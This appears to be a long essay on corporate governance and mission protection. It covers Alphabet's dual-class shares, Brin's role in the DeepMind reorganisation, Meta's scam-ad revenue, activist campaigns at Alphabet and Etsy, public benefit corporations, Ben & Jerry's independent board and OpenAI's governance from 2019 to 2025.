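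The founders stepped back further in December 2019, when they gave up their executive posts. They still formally have a direct role through the board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai. But *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports that this committee did not meet in 2025, the year Google deleted its list of AI it would not build. The founders may have discussed the change informally, and there is no public record of either opposing it. Whether they approved of it or paid little attention, they did not use their voting majority to keep the promise in place.

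### Brin's return and the reorganisation of DeepMind

In 2026 Brin was closely involved again, and he used his influence to press Google to develop AI faster. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people, describes him as steering the company's AI work without an executive title. In April he told hundreds of staff at a meeting that Google DeepMind had to move faster. Anthropic had just pulled ahead with a preview of Mythos, and Brin wanted key people to concentrate on Gemini, Google's competing family of models. He also pushed the company to put more resources into AI that can improve itself without human help.

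Brin has described his role in similar terms. At an event in June, he said he would "poke and prod" Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, and the Gemini team, and that he was sometimes "a little bit disruptive", according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

On 5 August Google announced that Kavukcuoglu would take over the daily running of DeepMind. Hassabis gave up the chief executive title and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the chief executive title and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). One of Cai's sources said he had Brin's backing.

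Hassabis had sometimes put research ahead of income. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters investigation that found he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Bao, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, relays a Financial Times report that executives had also argued over AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Hassabis gave it away, and it won him a Nobel Prize but made Google almost no money. A person close to Google disputed that there was tension with him.

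Google also moved several non-technical teams out of DeepMind and into the parent company. One of them, a group of about 90 people working on AI responsibility, joined the global affairs department in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that this brought the group closer to the company's lobbying, and that some staff feared it would be less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. No report says that Brin asked for this move. The team may do the same work as before, and being closer to head office could give it more influence over other products. But its members now work in a department whose main job is to defend Google's interests, which would make it easier for them to agree with the company than to press awkward findings.

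Hassabis and his co-founders wanted protections for DeepMind's work when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but Google reduced DeepMind's independence over the following years. Dual-class shares didn't help them because the extra votes belong to Google's founders. A company that joins Alphabet with its own mission therefore depends on Page and Brin caring about that mission too.

The reorganisation suggests that a founder with nothing to fear from shareholders can still feel intense pressure from competitors. Google was months late with its best model, several of its leading researchers had left for rivals, and it planned to spend as much as $205 billion on equipment and buildings that year. Shares with ten votes each could not make researchers stay or customers choose Gemini. The reorganisation does not show that Brin has given up his principles, because he may think that the best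 thing he can do for the world is to make sure Google builds the most capable AI. Cai's account also relies on anonymous sources, and Google declined to answer questions about Brin's role.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same week after 27 years to help start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Nolan reports that Dean explained the move by saying a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Google's founders had designed their share structure to give themselves that freedom inside a public company. Dean had watched the structure operate from the start, and he seems to have concluded that he would have more freedom elsewhere. He no doubt had other reasons to leave, and Alphabet is an investor in Discovery Loop.

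### Meta and its income from scam advertisements

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, has more control over its parent company, Meta, than Page and Brin have over Alphabet. He has less than 14 per cent of the shares but about 61 per cent of the votes, almost exactly what the formula predicts. He is also chairman and chief executive, so nobody can attribute Meta's conduct to an absent founder.

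In November 2025 Horwitz reported on Meta's internal documents in a Reuters investigation, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraud ads, documents show*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from those with the clearest signs of fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more, which was meant to discourage them but also brought in money from those who stayed.

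According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4 per cent of what Meta expected to earn in six months from the most obviously suspect advertisements. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than it was earning.

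Meta said that the documents gave a selective view of its approach. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a better figure. He said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The documents show that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from such advertisements gradually, to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. So the company was acting against fraud, but apparently at a pace it could afford.

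Zuckerberg could have cut fraudulent advertising faster. In 2024 Meta's virtual reality division, which he has championed for years, made an operating loss of $17.7 billion, slightly more than the disputed estimate of the company's income from scams. Many investors disliked that spending but could not stop it. The comparison is imperfect because he expects virtual reality to make money one day, whereas income lost by turning away fraudulent advertisers may never come back. Still, it shows that control let Zuckerberg bear a large cost for something he wanted, and that he accepted a larger one for virtual reality than for reducing fraud.

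Shareholders once limited Mark Zuckerberg's control. In 2016 Facebook proposed non-voting shares like Google's, so that he could give away most of his wealth without losing his voting majority. Investors sued, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. By then Facebook's share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control without the new shares.

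### What happens as founder-controlled companies age

Most research on dual-class companies is about whether they are worth more to investors. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of such companies in the United States. Dual-class shares separate a person's claim on profits from their votes, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Founders may choose extra votes for reasons that also affect a company's value. The researchers used a second method to allow for this, and its estimates were similar but much less certain.

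Shareholders lose money whether a founder uses his votes to pay himself too much, make bad investments or keep a costly standard that the public would applaud, so we cannot tell from a low valuation what he is doing with them. These studies are therefore good evidence on whether founder control makes investors richer, but only indirect evidence on whether it preserves a mission.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar companies that gave every share one vote. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but on average the advantage had disappeared six to nine years later. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found the same pattern in business performance. Young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as others, but as they matured, their profit margins, innovation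 and output per worker fell behind.

One explanation is that a founder's vision is most valuable when a company is young and outsiders do not yet understand it. Later the market changes, the founder's knowledge goes out of date and his attention wanders, but nobody can replace him. Another possibility is that founders can insist on extra votes only when investors are unusually excited about a company, and that the excitement fades. That would explain falling valuations, but it fits less well with falling productivity.

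Alphabet is an exception to the average. It is among the most valuable companies in the world 22 years after going public. Unusually, its founders kept their votes but handed the business to a professional chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so its success may owe as much to him as to founder control.

### Voting rights that expire

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that founders will not give up control when it stops being useful to the company. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a company that would be worth $10 billion more if he gave up his extra votes. He would gain $1 billion, but if he values being in charge at $2 billion, he keeps the votes and the other shareholders miss out on $9 billion. The smaller his stake, the less he gains from giving up control, so non-voting shares make the problem worse by letting founders keep control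 while owning less of the company.

They suggest that extra votes should expire after a fixed time, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made a similar case in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. His staff found little difference in value at first between dual-class companies whose extra votes would expire and those whose extra votes were permanent, but seven or more years after flotation, the companies with permanent votes were worth much less. Companies choose whether to set an expiry date, so founders who accept one may just be better at running companies. Under the proposal that PRI published, Alphabet would move to one vote per share within about seven years. Alphabet's board opposes this, arguing that the present structure gives the company strategic flexibility.

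An expiry date on founders' extra votes would help investors more reliably than it would help a company's mission. If Google's extra votes had lapsed seven years after its flotation, outside shareholders would have taken control in August 2011, nine months before it announced that it would charge merchants. They would probably not have objected. If the votes had lapsed when Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, outside shareholders would have had control when Google dropped its promise on weapons, and they would have had even less reason than the founders to keep it.

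Google left China in the sixth year after it went public, when the founders' extra votes would still have been in force under a seven-year limit. Such a limit would have done little harm to Google's mission if the founders were becoming less willing to give up income anyway. The harm would have been greater if they privately blocked worse decisions in later years, which outsiders can't know.

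## How shareholders influence a company they cannot outvote

Page and Brin can outvote all of Alphabet's other shareholders, but they don't control its share price, which affects what staff and executives earn and how cheaply the company can raise money or buy other businesses. Managers also worry about missing analysts' profit forecasts. Investors with very few votes can still campaign in public.

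### The share price as pay and as money

Alphabet spent $24.95 billion on share-based pay in 2025, or about $131,000 for each employee. If its share price fell by a fifth, it would have to give employees 25% more shares to pay them the same amount, or risk losing some of them. Google had this problem during the financial crisis. Its share price fell from over $700 in late 2007 to around $300, which left most staff with options to buy shares at above the market price. In 2009 Google let them swap these for options at the current price, at an expected cost of about $460 million. The founders' votes did not protect Google from this pressure, because unhappy employees could leave.

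Senior executives have a stronger interest in the share price. Some of their pay depends on how Alphabet's three-year return to shareholders ranks among the large US companies in the S&P 100 index, according to its proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026). If it ranks in the top quarter, they receive twice the target number of shares. Alphabet returned 204 per cent to shareholders from 2023 to 2025, more than about 93 per cent of the companies did. Pichai received 1.35 million shares from one award, worth about $400 million at the April 2026 share price.

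A small cost would hardly have affected Pichai, although the scheme seems to give him a powerful reason to avoid costly standards. If a standard had lowered Alphabet's share price by 1 per cent at the end of 2025, the return would still have been about 201 per cent, almost certainly in the top quarter. Pichai would have received the same number of shares, but they would have been worth $4 million less. The scheme puts more pressure on executives whose company ranks near the middle, where a slightly lower return also means fewer shares.

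The founders could change this arrangement, since they can elect or remove the directors who set executives' pay. Outside shareholders apparently want them to. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 41 per cent of votes from outside Class B supported the executives' pay in June 2026. The motion still passed, and shareholders will not vote on pay again until 2029.

A company can also use its shares to buy other companies. Google bought YouTube in 2006 with $1.65 billion of its own shares, and if the share price had been lower, it would have had to give up more of them. Google seldom needed to sell shares to raise cash, though. In 2004 it told investors that it had "adequate cash to fund our business" and that this gave it the flexibility to plan for the long run.

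Spending on AI has reduced that flexibility. Alphabet (2026) told investors in June that it expected to spend $180–190 billion on equipment and buildings that year, more than the $174 billion its operations had generated in the previous 12 months. It planned to sell about $85 billion of new shares. Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) reported that $10 billion of this would come from Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and that Alphabet would sell another $40 billion gradually on the stock market. In July Alphabet raised its spending plans again and its share price fell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

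Alphabet still depends on investors much less than a young company does. It was worth about $4.4 trillion in June 2026, so selling $85 billion of new shares would increase its share count by 1.9 per cent, or by 2.4 per cent if the share price were a fifth lower. A start-up worth $100 million that needs to raise $50 million must increase its share count by 50 per cent, or by 62.5 per cent after the same fall in price. Investors therefore have most influence over companies that are small compared with the money they need.

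### Pressure to meet forecasts

Analysts at banks and brokers predict large companies' quarterly profits, and a company's shares often fall if it earns less than they predicted. Many companies publish their own forecasts, known as earnings guidance, which analysts use as a starting point and which give managers a target to meet.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what they would do to meet an earnings target. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if that cost the company some value. Separately, 78 per cent said they would give up value to make earnings smoother, though most of these would accept only a small loss. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual decisions, but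 the executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money.

Analysts' forecasts probably put most pressure on a costly standard in its first year. Suppose a company expected to earn $100 million adopts a standard that costs it $3 million a year. It misses that year's forecast by 3 per cent, but analysts will have allowed for the cost by the following year. If growth later slows and the company is about to fall $3 million short, the standard may start to look expensive, even if nobody had minded it for years, because dropping it would close the gap.

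Google's founders promised in 2004 not to publish earnings guidance. They also said that Google released improvements to its advertising system at once, even when waiting would have made its results smoother. Analysts made forecasts anyway, and in January 2006 Google reported lower quarterly profit than they expected, for the first time since going public. Its shares fell by about 7 per cent the next day.

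More than twenty years later, Alphabet still gives no earnings guidance. Its June 2026 presentation forecast its spending but not its profit. This is one of the founders' better-kept promises, though it did not prevent the alarm over revenue in 2019.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied a broader effect of having outside shareholders by comparing companies that went public with companies that applied to do so and then withdrew. Weak companies might be more likely to withdraw, so he used movements in the Nasdaq, a US stock market index, in the two months after each application. A fall in the index makes companies more likely to withdraw but has little to do with how inventive they are. Going public reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40 per cent, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. Some of their best inventors left, and those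 who stayed became less productive.

The companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from others, so they did not necessarily become less innovative. Bernstein found a smaller decline at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers take more risks when they are harder to remove. That supports the founders' reason for keeping control, at least for research.

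### How Google tightened its spending

Google became more careful with money in 2015, when Ruth Porat arrived from Morgan Stanley as chief financial officer. Its shares rose 16 per cent on 17 July, the day after she first presented its results and talked about controlling costs. The rise added about $65 billion to Google's value, including roughly $4 billion for each founder. In October the company announced its first share buyback. Early in 2016 it began reporting the losses of its "Other Bets", long-shot projects such as self-driving cars, separately from Google's results.

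Investors had wanted all this, but no activist investor was running a campaign at the time, and Page and Brin could have refused. They had also become much richer in a day because investors liked what Porat said. Founders who own a lot of shares care about the price because, like other shareholders, they gain when it rises.

The tighter budgets did not end Google's long-term projects. In 2004 the founders said they would fund projects with a 10 per cent chance of earning a billion dollars, and in 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo. Alphabet kept paying for it through years of losses, and in February 2026 investors valued Waymo at $126 billion. Google therefore kept its promise to think long term, at least about investments that might make money, more fully than it kept several of its promises about how it would treat users.

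### TCI's campaign for lower costs

On 15 November 2022 TCI, a London hedge fund, published a letter urging Pichai to take "aggressive action" on costs, Bloomberg reported. Its founder, Christopher Hohn, argued that Alphabet had too many employees and paid them too much. He also wanted a public target for profit margins, larger share buybacks and smaller losses at Other Bets. TCI's $6 billion stake was less than 0.5 per cent of the company.

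Two months later, in January 2023, Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, about 6 per cent of its staff. It would probably have cut jobs without TCI, though the letter may have affected how many or when. Alphabet had already begun to economise before the letter. Pichai had slowed hiring in July 2022, and in September, according to Data Center Dynamics, he said he hoped to make the company 20 per cent more efficient. Advertising was growing slowly, and Meta had announced 11,000 job cuts six days before the letter. Amazon and Microsoft also announced large cuts that winter.

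On the day of the announcement, Hohn wrote to Pichai again and asked him to cut the workforce further, to about 150,000, Fortune (2023) reported. TCI's influence is easier to judge from what Alphabet did over the next three years.

| What TCI wanted | Around the time of its letter | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff | 186,779 | 190,820 |
| Lower pay (median employee) | $295,884 (2021) | $310,826 |
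| Higher operating margin | 26% | 32% |
| Larger share buybacks | $59 billion | $46 billion |
| Smaller losses at Other Bets | $6.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

The first two figures in the middle column come from Silicon Republic's *Activist investor urges Alphabet to cut headcount and costs* (2022) and International Business Times. Median pay rose by 5 per cent while US prices rose by almost a fifth, so TCI got some of what it wanted on pay. The margin improved greatly, but mainly because revenue grew by over 40 per cent while staff numbers changed little. Alphabet had more employees at the end of 2025 than when TCI urged it to cut headcount.

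In April 2024 Alphabet announced its first dividend, of 20 cents a share. TCI had asked for buybacks instead, and Meta had introduced a dividend two months earlier, so there is little reason to credit TCI. The dividend cost $10 billion in 2025. Alphabet cut its buybacks by more than that the same year to help pay for data centres, which again suggests that its managers were following their own plans.

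The founders' letter had told investors to "expect us to add benefits rather than pare them down over time". In 2023 Google cut back on its cafés, fitness classes and new laptops, which staff had valued. Free meals are not a standard in the sense used here, but the founders had justified the meals and their standards in the same way, as good for the company in the long run. Managers stopped believing this when growth slowed.

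At Meta, the share price influenced a founder with even more votes. In October 2022 an investor published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Meta's shares had lost most of their value that year, which made it harder for the company to keep staff whom it paid partly in shares. Zuckerberg cut jobs within weeks and promised a "year of efficiency", but he continued to spend heavily on virtual reality.

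### Shareholders who asked for restraint

Shareholders also campaign for companies to be more careful about what they sell. In 2026 Zevin Asset Management, a small investment firm in Boston, led a proposal about how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. It asked Alphabet to report on whether gaps in its oversight could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion supported the proposal. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also supported it, against the advice of Alphabet's board.

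The group had less power than the $1.15 trillion suggests, because its members directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company.

Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) argued that Alphabet may be unable to see or stop what a government does with its technology. One example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Zevin also noted that Google had deleted its list of prohibited AI uses in 2025, and that the board had since removed references to civil and human rights from its committees' written duties.

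Zevin argued mostly from the risks to shareholders, such as fines, lawsuits, attacks on data centres and damage to Google's reputation. Another investor in the group told Nolan that students were refusing to work for Alphabet, which could make it harder to hire the best people. Both are arguments that the standards would pay for themselves, which is true only if avoiding these risks is worth more than the contracts.

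Alphabet's board replied that the company already had strong privacy controls, published counts of government requests for data and had a new committee to oversee legal and reputational risks. It called the proposed report duplicative. This answered part of the complaint, but investors cannot learn from those counts how an army uses software it has bought.

On 5 June 2026 the proposal received 6.01 per cent of the vote, or about 744 million of 12.37 billion votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support by assuming that all 8.36 billion Class B votes were cast with the board. On that assumption, about 18.5 per cent of the remaining 4.01 billion votes were in favour. This is close to the vote excluding insiders, although outsiders hold a few Class B shares and insiders hold some Class A shares.

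The proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes, because more than four fifths of the other votes were against it. This was despite the fact that it asked only for a report and would not have made Alphabet turn down any contract. Some of those shareholders may have cared about the issue but thought the report unnecessary. On the same day, an estimated 96 per cent of the votes outside Class B supported giving every share one vote, so outside shareholders will oppose the board when they see a clear benefit to themselves.

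The founders' votes make it harder for shareholders to resubmit a proposal. A US company can leave a proposal off its next ballot if it won less than 5 per cent of the vote the first time, and the threshold later rises to 15 per cent. Because Class B votes count towards the total, a proposal that the founders oppose needs about 46 per cent of the outside vote to reach 15 per cent, assuming 2026 turnout.

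Other proposals on AI have also failed. Alphabet's shareholders rejected three in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). A 2026 proposal on the data used to train AI did better, with an estimated 38 per cent of the votes outside Class B. Hart and Zingales thought shareholders would accept lower profits to prevent serious harm, but there is not yet evidence that most of Alphabet's outside shareholders support even studying such harm.

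### Etsy, a company without founder control

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, went public in April 2015 with one vote per share. It was a certified B Corp, meaning the non-profit B Lab had approved its treatment of workers, communities and the environment. Its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, wrote a letter to investors much like Google's, and Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* compares the two. He promised not to give quarterly or annual earnings guidance, because pressure to meet a target could lead Etsy to neglect its "larger mission over the long-term".

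Etsy had already loosened one of its best-known standards in 2013, when it began letting sellers use outside manufacturers. Many sellers thought this betrayed its commitment to handmade goods. Stock-market investors cannot have caused the change, because Etsy was not yet publicly traded.

Etsy's shares sold for $16 in its flotation and closed at $30 on the first day, but fell below $10 within a year. The company lost $54 million in 2015 and $30 million, or about 8 per cent of its revenue, in 2016. Its position was at least as weak as that of the company with costs of 97 in the earlier example, and it had no profit to spend on its principles.

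In spring 2017 a hedge fund called black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2 per cent of the shares, pressed Etsy to cut its costs and consider selling itself. It made its criticism public on 2 May, and the same day Etsy announced that it was cutting 80 jobs and replacing Dickerson with Josh Silverman, a director who had once run Skype. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, had also been buying shares. Etsy cut another 140 jobs in June, and about a fifth of the staff left that year.

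Silverman closed the team that oversaw Etsy's social and environmental work. Etsy had to become a public benefit corporation to remain a B Corp, but it decided against this in November 2017 and gave up its certification. By early 2018 it was also publishing annual forecasts, which Dickerson had promised not to do.

Black-and-white had more influence over Etsy than TCI had over Alphabet, although its stake was worth only tens of millions of dollars. Etsy's directors knew that other shareholders might support Black-and-white, or that someone might buy the company. But the board also had good reasons of its own to act, because Etsy was losing money and its growth was slowing. It announced the new chief executive too soon after the public criticism for the criticism to have prompted the decision. The private pressure may have mattered more.

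Shareholders did well for several years. Etsy made $82 million in 2017, helped by a tax benefit, and $349 million in 2020, when people stuck at home shopped online and bought millions of face masks from its sellers. Its shares rose from about $11 in May 2017 to almost $300 in November 2021. Etsy then lost $694 million in 2022 after writing down the value of businesses it had bought. By the end of 2024 its shares had fallen by more than four fifths, but they were still worth nearly five times as much as when Silverman took over.

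Silverman cancelled projects, improved the site's search engine and raised the fee on each sale from 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2018. These changes could have raised profit whether or not Etsy remained a B Corp, so we cannot conclude that it became profitable by dropping its standards. Etsy also kept some of its environmental aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries. The B Corp certificate may have cost Etsy little, but too few people defended it once the company was in trouble.

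Sellers paid for part of the recovery. Etsy raised its fee again in 2022, to 6.5 per cent, and thousands of sellers closed their shops for a week in protest. Most had few other places to find as many customers.

### Whether activist investors improve companies

Activist investors promise recoveries like Etsy's, and research suggests they sometimes deliver them. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) examined hedge fund campaigns in the United States from 2001 to 2006. Shares in the targeted companies rose about 7 per cent more than the market around the time each campaign became public, and kept the gain over the next year. The funds achieved at least some of their aims in about two thirds of cases.

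Hedge funds might target companies that were about to improve anyway, so *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Brav, Jiang and Kim, 2015) examines individual factories using US census data. Productivity at the targets' factories had been falling before the campaigns and recovered within about three years. Workers produced more per hour, but their wages did not rise, so shareholders kept most of the benefit.

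The average gain is a poor guide to companies as large as Alphabet. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2019), deHaan, Larcker and McClure found that the long-run gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average. Shareholders in the other four fifths had no statistically significant gain.

*Disentangling the Effects of Hedge Fund Activism on Firm Financial and Social Performance* (DesJardine and Durand, 2020) compared US companies that hedge funds targeted between 2000 and 2016 with similar companies that they did not target. The targets' market value and profitability rose at first, but the gains soon faded. Their cash flow, investment and social responsibility ratings fell and stayed lower for years. Brav and his co-authors found that the financial gains lasted longer. The two research teams chose different comparison companies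 and measures. Companies that were already struggling might also have continued to struggle even without an activist.

The fall in responsibility ratings fits what happened at Etsy, but it does not show which standards companies dropped. Activists have little reason to attack standards that clearly pay for themselves, though they may do so by mistake if the cost appears in this year's accounts and the benefit comes later. Dual-class companies are also less attractive targets because an activist cannot threaten to replace their directors, so these studies are a better guide to what could happen at companies like Etsy than at companies like Google.

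## Legal duties and company structures meant to protect a mission

Etsy gave up its B Corp certification rather than become a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that want to balance profit with a public purpose. Many directors of ordinary companies think they have a legal duty to put profit first. In principle they are mostly right under US law, but courts seldom enforce this duty.

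### How much profit directors may give up

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to promote the company's value for its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, the courts also presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder has to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the decision, before a judge will look closely at whether the decision was good.

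Other states have a similar rule, and in 1968 an Illinois court applied it to the Chicago Cubs. The baseball club was losing money, and a shareholder sued because it would not install floodlights for night games. Its president, Philip Wrigley, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case, partly because a declining neighbourhood could hurt the club in the long run.

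Directors face more legal risk when they admit that a policy will never benefit shareholders. eBay bought 28.4 per cent of Craigslist in 2004, and three years later it launched a competing site in the United States. Craigslist's other two shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, responded with several defensive measures, including a "poison pill" that would have made it prohibitively expensive for eBay to buy more shares. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture of public service, even after their deaths.

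In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge, William Chandler, cancelled Craigslist's poison pill. He refused to accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" aimed not to maximise a for-profit company's economic value for its shareholders. But he did not order Craigslist to charge for more listings, and most of them stayed free. Courts also review defences against another shareholder more strictly than ordinary business decisions.

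Google's founders were in a much safer legal position because they told investors that their principles would pay off in the long term. The law therefore gives companies a reason to say that every standard pays for itself, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which standards a company would keep at a loss.

Directors have less freedom when they sell the company. Under a 1986 Delaware ruling involving the cosmetics company Revlon, directors who decide to sell control for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. Suppose one bidder offers $120 a share and plans to drop the company's standards, while another offers $115 and would keep them. If both offers are equally likely to go through, the directors must accept the $120 offer.

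In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. That may be too strong, because Delaware courts have sometimes let directors turn down a high offer and keep the company independent.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

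Delaware created its version of the public benefit corporation in 2013. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They could choose the $115 bid, and they can openly adopt a standard that will never pay for itself. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that managers of ordinary companies can also give up profit for the public good if they do so modestly, subtly or occasionally. A public benefit corporation lets its managers do so on a large scale and indefinitely.

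The form allows directors to put the mission first but hardly obliges them to. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and directors generally satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Directors who nearly always favour profit could probably meet that test.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's flotation price, about 24,000 shares, a tiny fraction of the company, would be enough. But the people who would benefit most from such a lawsuit are often not shareholders, and investors who care mainly about money have no reason to bring one. This helps explain why courts have said so little about how directors should strike the balance. There are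 also few listed public benefit corporations. ABC News mentions the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic.

Shareholders still normally elect the directors, and a majority of votes can turn the company back into an ordinary one. The legal form therefore protects directors from lawsuits more than it protects the mission from new owners or from existing owners who change their minds.

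### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

A few companies have gone further and appointed mission guardians, people with the power to override investors to protect the company's purpose. Fried and Reiter know of only three such companies whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Foundations and trusts control many other companies without such a conflict. Some of these companies, such as Patagonia and Bosch, have no outside investors seeking profit. Others have missions that depend on profit. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, supports a school for disadvantaged children, so it wants large dividends, as other shareholders do.

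When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with 11 seats. Unilever could not remove the directors in nine of those seats, and they chose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

This worked without an open dispute for two decades. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. If so, the board preserved a standard that Unilever would have dropped.

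In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Israeli law did not let him sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.

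Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum. Magnum introduced term limits that removed the Ben & Jerry's board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging these changes in court.

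Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. The claim that they harmed investors has less support. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results in the same week or so. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which is even harder to attribute to the announcement. The guardians also gained something, since Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though he does not say which.

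*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead blames the parent company's unchecked power over a subsidiary with a social purpose. The two explanations are compatible, because the independent directors had enough power to start a dispute with Unilever, but Unilever owned the business and could sell the part in dispute.

### OpenAI from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI ended up with a board that could put its mission ahead of profit largely because it began, in 2015, as a non-profit. The non-profit's directors choose their own successors. Donations could not pay for OpenAI's plans, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It capped investors' profits at a multiple of what they put in, and told them it would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The non-profit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make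 it profitable.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board and fired Altman as chief executive. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Concern about safety seems to have been part of the reason. When an executive objected that the board could not let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

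Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him. Many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him left. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the exact causes of the firing remain in dispute, though an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust.

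In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, allowed OpenAI to remove the cap but insisted that the non-profit keep control.

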